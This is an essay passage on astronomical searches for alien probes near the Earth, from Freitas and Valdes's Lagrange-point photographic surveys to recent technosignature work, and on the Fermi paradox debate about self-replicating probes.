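Each photograph combined two ten-minute exposures, with the telescope shifted slightly between them so that a real object would appear twice, at a known separation, and could be told apart from a flaw in the film. Freitas and Valdes searched every frame with a microfiche reader and found nothing. They concluded that no object as large as Skylab, the American space station of the 1970s, was at L4 or L5 or in the predicted orbits. That goes somewhat beyond their data, because they photographed only a patch about two degrees wide at each position. Even a limiting artifact 10 metres across would have been about one magnitude too faint for them to detect.

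The second search was much better. Valdes and Freitas (1983), in *A Search for Objects near the Earth-Moon Lagrangian Points*, took 137 plates during three visits to Kitt Peak in Arizona in 1981 and 1982. In 56 hours of observing, their 0.61-metre wide-field telescope covered these areas:

| Region | Area of sky | Faintest magnitude | Smallest object as reflective as the Moon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around L4 | 48° × 5° | 17–19 | 1–3 m |
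| Around L5 | 55–60° × 5° | 17–19 | 1–3 m |
| L3, opposite the Moon | 25° × 13° | 17–19 | 1–3 m |
| Around the Moon, with L1 and L2 | 15° × 24° | 10–18 | 3–60 m |
| Sun–Earth L2, 1.5 million km from Earth | 14° × 14° | 14–16 | 20–40 m |

The 1985 overview gives a fainter limit for Sun–Earth L2, magnitude 17 to 19. The 1983 figure is more believable because the telescope tracked the stars when observing L2, and an object there would drift about 74 arcseconds against them during a half-hour exposure.

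Both men examined every plate independently. They also tried software to find pairs of matching images. On one plate, it reduced 3,000 detections to about two dozen pairs, which they checked by eye. It also found 93 percent of the artificial pairs they had planted. The other five plates they tried had too many star trails for the software to work. They found many ordinary asteroids in the direction of Sun–Earth L2 but nothing in orbit with the Earth and Moon.

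Freitas (1984), in *Fermi's Paradox*, called these the first two searches for interstellar probes in Earth orbit. They were the first to use telescopes for that purpose, but the 1985 overview also lists a 1973–74 radio experiment in which Lawton and Newton looked for delayed echoes from L4 and L5. Earlier astronomers, including Pluto's discoverer, Clyde Tombaugh, had photographed parts of the same space to look for small natural moons.

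### What a thorough search would take

Freitas's 1983 formula shows how far these efforts were from a complete search. If one exposure has a small probability p of catching the object, the chance of catching it at least once in n exposures is 1 − e^(−np). The observer doesn't know where the object is or how fast it crosses the sky. If the region contains N_f telescope fields and the observer must try N_a tracking speeds in each of two directions, then p = 1/(N_f N_a²).

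The regions around the Lagrange points L4 and L5 together cover 900 square degrees of sky. Freitas assumed the search would use the wide-field telescope at Palomar in California, which covers 44 square degrees and reaches magnitude 21 in 15 minutes. He wanted 99 percent confidence after using 3 percent of the telescope's time for two years.

- **Exposures:** 3 percent of two years is 1.9 million seconds, enough for about 2,100 exposures.
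- **Combinations:** 99 percent confidence requires np = 4.6, so these exposures can cover about 457 combinations of field and speed.
- **Speeds:** the region holds 900/44 = 20.5 fields, which leaves 22 combinations for each field, or about 4.7 speeds in each direction.
- **Trailing:** the possible speeds span 1.1×10⁻⁴ degrees per second. Divided into 4.7 steps, that range lets an image drift 0.021 degrees in 15 minutes, about 70 times the telescope's resolution.
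- **Brightness lost:** 2.5 log₁₀ 70 = 4.6 magnitudes, so the limit falls from 21 to 16.4.
- **Size:** at the Moon's distance, a limiting artifact of radius R metres has a magnitude of about 18.7 − 5 log₁₀ R. A limit of 16.4 gives R ≈ 3 metres.

Trying fewer speeds would lengthen the trails and hide more objects, while trying more would take longer than the two years. Searching for smaller objects quickly becomes impractical, because the time needed rises as 1/R⁴. At the same rate of telescope use, finding an object one metre in radius would take about 140 years. Freitas noted that the formula is pessimistic, since it assumes random pointing and a planned search would waste fewer exposures. High Earth orbits are even harder to search, because they cover the whole sky and a range of speeds 47 times wider. In two years, the same telescope could find only objects about 40 metres in radius or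 larger.

The formula also shows that the main weakness of the 1981–82 search was the limited range of speeds it covered. For most of the L4 and L5 plates, the telescope followed the Moon's motion. The image of an object at the edge of the expected range would have smeared over some 160 resolution widths in 15 minutes and dimmed by 5.5 magnitudes, so the object would have needed to be about 13 times larger to show up. The plates also covered only about 60 percent of the 900 square degrees. They are good evidence against objects a few metres across that move almost exactly with the Moon or keep to the predicted positions, but much weaker evidence against anything else.

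### How much remains unexplored

In *Extraterrestrial Intelligence in the Solar System*, Freitas (1983) concluded that at least 99.999 percent of the Solar System's orbital space was unexplored. He calculated that the best telescopes could see a motionless, mirror-bright 10-metre object only within 1 astronomical unit (AU, the distance from the Earth to the Sun), a volume of about 4 cubic AU. A sphere enclosing Pluto's orbit has a volume of 260,000 cubic AU. Those 4 cubic AU would leave 99.998 percent of the sphere unexplored, but no one had surveyed the whole sky to that depth, so his figure was if anything too low.

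Freitas (1985) added in *There Is No Fermi Paradox* that 99.96 percent of the Solar System's surface area was unexamined at a resolution of 1 to 10 metres. Of 130 billion square kilometres, he counted 50 million as surveyed, nearly all of them on Earth. More than nine-tenths of the 130 billion must be the cloud tops of the giant planets, where a probe could not land. The solid surfaces beyond Earth total only about 1.1 billion square kilometres.

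The Moon makes up about 3.5 percent of that solid surface, and NASA's Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter has since photographed it at resolutions down to half a metre. Ellery considers the maps of the Earth and Moon good enough to rule out artifacts on the surface, though not buried ones. That conclusion is too strong, because a person or a program also has to inspect the images. In the tests Ellery cites, software found the remains of Apollo and other spacecraft at a few known sites, which is encouraging but far from a search of the whole Moon.

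Modern surveys have greatly improved the search of orbital space close to the Earth but have barely changed it farther out. The Palomar telescope in Freitas's calculation now has a digital camera and is used for the Zwicky Transient Facility survey, which reaches about magnitude 20.5 in 30 seconds. In that time an object at the Moon's distance trails by only about 15 arcseconds, which makes the detection limit about 3 magnitudes brighter. A single exposure could therefore show a limiting artifact less than 2 metres in radius, better than Freitas's two-year plan, if software could distinguish its short streak from those of satellites. But the survey could not detect a 10-metre limiting artifact beyond about 0.03 AU, so the unexplored share of the whole volume is still far above 99.999 percent.

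These percentages give every cubic kilometre equal weight, as if a probe were as likely to be near Pluto as near the Earth. Freitas argued that probes would be more likely to settle near the Earth. If he was right, the important space is small and already partly searched; otherwise, there was no special reason to look where his two searches did.

### Would a probe stay near the Earth?

The evidence from orbital mechanics for L4 and L5 is mixed. Katz (1975), in *Numerical orbits near the triangular lunar libration points*, calculated that a particle placed at one of the points leaves its vicinity in three years when the orbits of the Earth and Moon have their true, slightly oval shapes. Later simulations found paths some distance from the points that last at least 1,000 years, but they swing above and below the plane of the Moon's orbit. The 1981–82 plates reached only 2.5 degrees either side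 of that plane, about half the height of the region that Freitas defined. A thousand years is far short of the million he wanted, though the simulations ran no longer than that. A probe with thrusters could stay anywhere, but it would need the extra fuel and machinery he hoped to avoid.

The rest of Freitas's argument depends on a probe that finds the Earth interesting enough to watch for a million years, yet neither contacts its inhabitants nor hides from them. He compared this to casual observation by a civilization that has met many others. That is possible, but other writers assumed equally plausible motives and reached different conclusions. Michael Papagiannis thought the asteroid belt was a good place for alien colonies, and in *An Infrared Search in Our Solar System* he proposed looking for signs of them in data from the satellite IRAS. Vidal, Fields and colleagues (2026), in *The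 Search for Technosignatures*, find it absurd that explorers would travel for millennia to a system with life and then avoid the living planet. Freitas's choice to search near the Moon was practical because it needed only a modest telescope, but that is not evidence that probes are there.

### Searches in 2025 and 2026

Anyone repeating Freitas's work today has to deal with thousands of satellites and millions of pieces of debris. Villarroel, Watters and colleagues (2025), in *A Cost-Effective Search for Extraterrestrial Probes in the Solar System*, describe two methods for avoiding this problem that astronomers have already tried.

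One way to search is to study photographic plates from before October 1957, when the first satellite, Sputnik, went up. A flat, rotating object in high orbit would flash in the sunlight and leave a row of star-like points on the plate. Villarroel and colleagues had found a few candidate alignments in earlier work, and a Palomar plate from 19 July 1952 shows three bright "stars" that appeared and vanished within 50 minutes. They call this case puzzling and convincing, but they say the origin of the candidate alignments is unknown and could be atmospheric.

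The obvious alternative explanation for the flashes is damaged emulsion. Valdes and Freitas dismissed most of their own candidates as emulsion defects, which they could do because they had arranged for every real object to appear twice. Plates taken for other purposes lack this safeguard, so the flashes remain unexplained marks. The case would be much stronger if plates from two telescopes showed the same event.

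The other approach uses the Earth's shadow, where satellites cannot reflect sunlight, so a flash must come from an object with its own light. Villarroel and colleagues examined 11,029 one-off detections made by the Zwicky survey between 2019 and 2022, of which 262 lay in the shadow at the height of geosynchronous satellites. Nearly all the interesting cases were known asteroids. One uncatalogued object, of about magnitude 17, moved 430 arcseconds in 100 minutes on 11 February 2021, about six times as fast as a typical main-belt asteroid. Its predicted position in a later image fell in a gap between detectors. The team thinks it may be an asteroid, which its path near the plane of the planets supports. An asteroid would be beyond the shadow and reflecting sunlight. The method cannot find a dead or unlit probe near the Earth, so it covers very little of what Freitas was looking for.

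Other astronomers now examine objects that pass through the solar system from interstellar space. Freitas had dismissed flyby probes as poor explorers and almost impossible to spot, but astronomers have found three interstellar objects since 2017. The first, 'Oumuamua, had no visible tail, yet it accelerated slightly in a way gravity could not explain. Shmuel Bialy and Avi Loeb suggested that sunlight was pushing a very thin object, perhaps an artificial sail. Davenport, Sheikh and colleagues (2025), in *Technosignature Searches of Interstellar Objects*, reply that such a shape does not fit its changes in brightness, and that escaping gas or sunlight acting on a natural body can account for the acceleration. The second and third objects, Borisov and 3I/ATLAS, are active comets. Astronomers have observed all three with radio telescopes, and Davenport and colleagues found no credible evidence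 that any of them is artificial.

They recommend watching for sudden changes of course, and cite an object called 2001 DO47, which astronomers had listed as a near-Earth asteroid until radar detected it manoeuvring. It was NASA's Wind spacecraft. A probe that never used its engine might stay in the asteroid catalogue indefinitely. The new Rubin Observatory in Chile should find between 6 and 51 more interstellar objects in ten years, enough to show what a normal one looks like.

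Freitas thought he had little chance of seeing replicators, but Ellery's 2025 paper suggests looking for their industrial waste. Ellery expects little success on asteroids, because the clays and other minerals left by processing resemble natural ones and an efficient replicator would recycle its machinery. The Moon is more promising. If a probe used thorium reactors like those in Ellery's lunar design, its spent fuel would contain neodymium-144 and barium-137 in an abnormal ratio to thorium. At Oklo in Gabon, a shortage of uranium-235 similarly revealed that a uranium deposit had worked as a natural reactor about 1.8 billion years ago.

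No one has yet made the measurement, and it would be difficult. By Ellery's figures, 1.5 million lunar factories would burn almost 4,000 tonnes of thorium a year, while the Moon's crust holds about 10¹³ tonnes. In a century they would use less than a ten-millionth of it, so only concentrated waste would stand out. The proportion of thorium to other elements also varies naturally from place to place. An abnormal ratio of isotopes of a single element, as at Oklo, would be much more convincing evidence.

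Ellery also proposes that a probe might have buried gifts on the Moon in exchange for the resources it took, in places where only a technically advanced species could find them. Such gifts would fall under the rare exception that Freitas and Valdes allowed in 1985.

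## What the absence of probes shows about alien civilizations

Freitas's two searches found nothing, but that is evidence against alien civilizations only if we should expect their probes to be here. That depends partly on how fast probes could spread. In November 1980, Valdes and Freitas compared exploring the stars with ordinary probes built at home to exploring them with probes that copy themselves.

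### When copying pays

Valdes and Freitas assumed that one star in ten is worth visiting, which puts targets about 13 light-years apart, and that every probe flies at a tenth of light speed. The home civilization finishes an ordinary probe every ten years. If each probe visits one star, the civilization has roughly T/10 reports after T years. In the other strategy it launches a single self-reproducing probe. If every probe makes m copies and the line runs for G generations, the number of stars explored is

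N = 1 + m + m² + … + m^G = (m^(G+1) − 1)/(m − 1)

Construction follows the 1980 timetable, 500 years for the factory and 500 for each copy.

In searches of up to about 1,000 stars, or 100 light-years, ordinary probes that each visit one star return more reports than self-reproducing probes. In larger searches, the slow start of self-reproduction matters less. The home factory would need ten million years to get a million reports from single-star probes. By the model's formulas, self-reproducing probes that each make ten copies would pass that number in their sixth generation, after roughly 60,000 years. Ordinary probes that travel from star to star stay competitive for longer, but self-reproducing probes outperform them too beyond about a million stars, or 1,000 light-years. Self-reproducing probes become cheaper sooner, from about 100 stars, given Freitas's estimate that REPRO would cost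 100 times as much as Daedalus.

Valdes and Freitas varied the speeds and building times and found that these thresholds hardly changed, but they did not allow for industrial growth at home. A FACTORY left to grow for 1,000 years, with its output of three REPROs every two years, could instead build about 300 craft the size of Daedalus a year. At that rate, building a million ordinary probes would take about 3,300 years, and the whole program would finish well before one that used self-reproducing probes. A civilization able to build REPRO might therefore do better to build more factories at home, unless it wanted to explore much more than a million stars or to spare its own moons.

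The two men also concluded that an ordinary probe found in the Solar System would probably come from within 1,000 light-years, and a self-reproducing one from much farther away. This conflicts with Freitas's later view that the factories would be in uninhabited systems and would send only simple explorers to places like ours. If so, an ordinary probe could belong to a network that began anywhere in the Galaxy.

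Self-copying probes are by far the best way to explore the whole Galaxy. If each probe makes ten copies of itself, 11 generations produce 10¹¹ probes, about one for every star. Building them takes about 60,000 years, but crossing the Galaxy's 100,000 light-years at a tenth of light speed takes a million. Freitas put the total time at about ten million years, a thousandth of the Galaxy's age.

### Tipler's conclusion

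Tipler used similar estimates to argue that we are alone. The journal received his paper, *Extraterrestrial Intelligent Beings Do Not Exist* (1980), in November 1979, eight months before Freitas published REPRO, so the two sets of estimates are independent.

Tipler reasoned that any species able to signal between stars would, within about a century, also have a machine of human-level intelligence that could build anything, including copies of itself. A chemical rocket with a boost from Jupiter and the Sun could carry the machine to a nearby star in 10,000 to 100,000 years, and three such probes would cost about three billion dollars, a tenth of the Apollo program. If the copies were equally slow, they would cover the Galaxy in 300 million years. If the machines built faster ships on arrival, and each hop of 5 light-years took 100 years of flight and 100 years of building, they would need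 4 million years. Replacing the 100 years of building with Freitas's generation time of 1,000 years raises this to 22 million years, which does not affect the argument.

Tipler then used the absence of probes to estimate how common such civilizations are. Roughly 10¹¹ stars are old enough to have produced a civilization whose probes would have reached us by now. Since no probes are here, the chance that a given star produces such a civilization is at most about 1 in 10¹¹, and the expected number of civilizations in the Galaxy is about one, our own.

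All of this assumes that no probes are here, and Tipler put a question mark after the word "fact" when he stated that premise. He conceded that advanced beings could hide. But he thought they would have arrived when the Earth had only single-celled life, so they would have had no reason to hide, and would have left the asteroid belt full of debris.

Freitas replied that we would never notice the loss of material. Together, 10¹¹ probes of 10¹⁰ kg each have about the mass of Ceres, the largest asteroid, and a single generation of ten has the mass of an asteroid 400 metres wide. These masses include only the finished, fuelled ships. Building each probe in his own 1980 design requires digging up 6×10¹³ kg of rock, so 10¹¹ of them would need 6×10²⁴ kg, the mass of the Earth. The Solar System can't have supplied the whole fleet. It could have supplied ten copies, but pits 20 metres deep would cover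 about 10,000 square kilometres, a third of the surface of a 100-km moon. Tipler was right that a factory like REPRO's would leave a mess, though the mess would more likely be on a moon of a giant planet than in the asteroid belt.

### Would anyone dare to build one?

Carl Sagan and William Newman answered Tipler in 1983 by arguing that no prudent civilization would build self-reproducing probes, because a faulty copy might escape its limits, destroy its makers, or turn all the matter in the Galaxy into more probes. They added, sarcastically, that by Tipler's reasoning every galaxy should already consist of probes. If they were right, the absence of such machines would reflect prudence and would not indicate how many civilizations exist.

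Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, answered that they overrated the danger. Exploring the Galaxy takes about 10¹¹ replications. A human body goes through about 10¹⁶ cell divisions in a lifetime, 100,000 times as many, and many people never get cancer. Engineers can plan ahead, so they should do better than evolution. The comparison is encouraging but loose, because a body can detect and kill its faulty cells, while a faulty probe alone in an empty system has only its own safeguards.

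Wiley also proposed that if we can't imagine a group of brilliant, wise humans running amok in this way, we shouldn't expect advanced probes to do so. This assumes that the probes are wise as well as brilliant, which is the point in dispute.

Tipler had already suggested building the controls so deeply into the program that a copy without them would not work. Ellery's editorial *The prospect of von Neumann probes* (2022) describes another safeguard, a counter that would erase the probe's memory after a set number of generations. It is modelled on the limit to how many times a living cell can divide. Ellery expects 24 generations to be enough to explore the Galaxy, and Valdes and Freitas had also given their probes a fixed number. But some cancer cells get around their limit, and Ellery accepts that probes would need several layers of protection.

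The main weakness in Sagan and Newman's argument is that it requires every civilization to be cautious. A single civilization that trusted its engineers, rightly or wrongly, would be enough to fill the Galaxy with probes.

Wiley then estimated how many probes should have reached us. He multiplied the number of societies that have ever existed, including colonies (10⁵ to 10¹⁰), by the fraction that send probes (at least a tenth), the number of missions each sends (1 to 10) and the fraction of the Galaxy each mission reaches (at least a hundredth). This gave between 100 and 100 billion probes in the Solar System now. However, the formula counts every probe that arrived, and some would since have broken down or left. The low figure also depends on there having been 100,000 societies, which nobody who shares Tipler's conclusion would accept.

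### Would the copies stay true to the design?

In 1980 Freitas considered whether his probes would evolve. He borrowed the typical mutation rate of genes, about one in a million per generation, and concluded that significant evolution would take at least a million generations. At 1,000 years per generation, that is 10⁹ years, a hundred times longer than the probes would need to explore the Galaxy. But two probes might land on opposite sides of the same moon, compare their memories and edit them deliberately. If probes exchanged plans in this way, as in sexual reproduction, useful changes could spread in parallel and the time would fall to between 10⁶ and 10⁷ years. Different species of machine might then have time to appear, perhaps even predators and prey.

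Christopher Chyba and Kevin Hand later proposed that probes are absent because some would mutate into predators that hunt other probes and stop the expansion. Wiley replied that a predator also has to stop and reproduce, so it can't overtake probes already moving away from it at full speed. A predator could keep probes out of the region behind it, as seen from the home star, but not out of the rest of the Galaxy.

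Freitas's calculation is about improvement, but decay could be much faster. Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, argued that decay would stop the probes close to home. The idea comes from cell biology. Ribosomes, the parts of a cell that make proteins, are partly made of protein, so inaccurate ribosomes make worse ribosomes. Below a critical accuracy, the errors grow until the cell fails, which biologists call an error catastrophe. A factory that builds slightly inaccurate machine tools has the same problem even if its plans remain perfect. REPRO's multiple memory stores would not help, but its Verifiers, which test its output, might.

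To illustrate, Kowald supposed that each generation works 95 percent as well as its parent, so that quality after n generations is S = 0.95ⁿ. Building a copy takes 425/(S − 0.1) years. This time starts at 500 years, similar to Freitas's figure, and becomes infinite when quality falls to 10 percent, at about the 45th generation. If stars are 5 light-years apart and probes fly at a hundredth of light speed, the first 100 light-years take 29,000 years, the next 100 take 114,000, and the expansion never gets past 225 light-years.

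That limit applies only if probes make short hops. In the plan Valdes and Freitas used, early generations fly far and later ones fill in the gaps, so 11 generations are enough for the whole Galaxy. After 11 generations at Kowald's rate of loss, quality is still 57 percent and making a copy takes about 900 years. But at a tenth of light speed, a hop of 50,000 light-years takes 500,000 years, and by the reliability figure Freitas took from Daedalus, a probe would have a 37 percent chance of surviving it. Sending a few spares would make up for the losses.

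Kowald accepted that accurate copying is possible, since living cells manage it. His main claim is that nobody would choose it, because it takes more time, builders live for a few thousand years at most, and results from distant stars would arrive long after their deaths. All builders may well have finite lives, but even some humans care about what happens after they die.

Ashworth (2022), in *Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes and Runaway Growth Reconsidered*, re-examined claims that such probes must fail after a certain number of generations. He considered growth rates, propulsion, and the motives of both the builders and the machines, and concluded that probes may spread freely across the Galaxy if conditions at the start are favourable. Copying errors could therefore explain the absence of some civilizations' probes, but probably not the absence of all of them.

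### Freitas's two objections

Freitas accepted that probes could fill the Galaxy and attacked the inference instead. In 1985 Freitas reduced it to four steps:

- If aliens exist, they have probably reached us.
- If they have reached us, we have probably noticed them.
- We have noticed nothing.
- So they have not reached us, and so there are none.

The argument would be valid without the word "probably", but something probable may fail to happen, so the premises can all be true and the conclusion false. In a popular version, Freitas used the same steps to reach the false conclusion that lemmings don't exist. They breed fast and travel far, so they should be everywhere, yet there are none in his garden.

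Freitas's argument is correct as deductive logic. But most scientific arguments are not deductive, and the natural fix is to treat the paradox as an argument about probabilities. Freitas rejected this in advance because there are no statistics on aliens, so any probabilities would be guesses. That is a good reason to distrust precise answers, but silence can still be evidence. If we would have even a small chance of noticing aliens, silence is less likely if they exist than if they don't, so it must lower the probability that they exist. The lemming example seems absurd only because zoologists have already seen lemmings.

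Bayes's rule can show how much our failure to notice aliens lowers the probability that they exist. Suppose, purely for illustration, that aliens are as likely as not to exist, and that if they do, there is a 90 percent chance that they are here. Let d be the chance that we would have noticed them if they were here. The probability that we notice nothing is then 1 − 0.9d if aliens exist and 1 if they don't, so the updated probability that they exist is (1 − 0.9d)/(2 − 0.9d).

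| Chance of noticing them if they are here | Chance of silence if they exist | Chance that they exist, given silence |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 19% | 16% |
| 50% | 55% | 35% |
| 1% | 99.1% | 49.8% |

Freitas's first objection fails against the probabilistic version of the argument, since in the top row silence is strong evidence even though every step is only probable. His second objection was that the evidence from non-observation is extraordinarily weak because so little of the Solar System had been searched, and the bottom row shows that this alone is enough to defeat the argument. Vidal and colleagues made the same reply in 2026. They calculated that a civilization moving at a tenth of light speed could have crossed the Galaxy 4,500 times since the Earth formed, but still called Hart and Tipler's conclusion flawed because hardly anyone has looked.

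Kowald concluded too quickly that there seems to be no probe in the Solar System. He cited NASA's Dawn spacecraft, which found none at Vesta or Ceres, but those are only two of the places where one might be.

The second objection has a consequence that Freitas did not mention. In the bottom row, the chance that aliens are in the Solar System now is 45 percent. Anyone who finds that incredible has to give up one of the other assumptions and think aliens less likely either to exist or to come.

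Freitas's account also works best if there are few probes. With a 1 percent chance of noticing each one, we would have a 63 percent chance of noticing at least one of a hundred independent probes, and noticing none would cut the probability of aliens to 30 percent. If the chance for each is one in 100,000, closer to Freitas's estimate of how much space had been searched, a hundred probes could easily escape notice, but we would almost certainly notice at least one of many millions. Wiley considered Freitas's account the most convincing one that allows for other civilizations in the Galaxy, but doubted that it could explain how millions of probes went unnoticed.

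Neither side has persuaded the other. Tipler repeated in *Intelligent Life in Cosmology* (2007) that the absence of aliens here shows there are none in our part of the Galaxy, and Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026) describes continuing debate prompted by his 1980 paper.

### The civilizations Freitas ruled out

Freitas conceded that, although searches have been incomplete, the survival of the Solar System rules out any nearby civilization that consumed whole planetary systems. He limited this conclusion to such "rapacious" civilizations and thought that millions of others might exist. He argued that most of these would have little reason to exploit distant stars, because moving cargo between stars may be impractical and knowledge would be the only thing worth bringing home.

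This again raises Hart's demand for an explanation that covers every civilization at every time, and Freitas admitted that arguments about motive can't meet it. He instead proposed "cosmic censorship," in which some unknown process, perhaps self-destruction, removes rapacious civilizations before they do much damage. He noted that 99.9 percent of species on Earth have died out. But as Tipler had pointed out, the death of a civilization doesn't stop probes it has already launched, so the process would have to remove every rapacious civilization before it launched its first probe.

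The physicet Geoffrey Landis proposed an explanation in 1998 that depends less on motives. In his model, each new colony has a fixed chance, such as one in three, of being one that founds more. If the chance is low enough, settlers end up surrounded by colonies that don't expand, and even if it is higher, some regions remain empty. Wiley showed that if colonies sometimes die out or change their minds, expansion can get past this barrier and, given enough time, reach everywhere. The model also fits probes poorly because, as Kowald observed, they would never question their mission.

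Freitas guessed in 1984 that 99 percent of possible types of civilization are not rapacious. The remaining 1 percent is still far too many to explain the absence of probes. If one civilization in a hundred were rapacious, a group of 69 would have only an even chance of containing none, and a group of 1,000 would have a 0.004 percent chance. For a million civilizations within reach of us to have an even chance, fewer than one in 1.4 million could be rapacious. The millions of civilizations Freitas proposed are therefore plausible only if the censorship is almost perfect, and he gave no mechanism that would make it so. Ashworth concluded more modestly that the absence of probes is a weak constraint which still allows for one industrial civilization in the Galaxy, or a very few.
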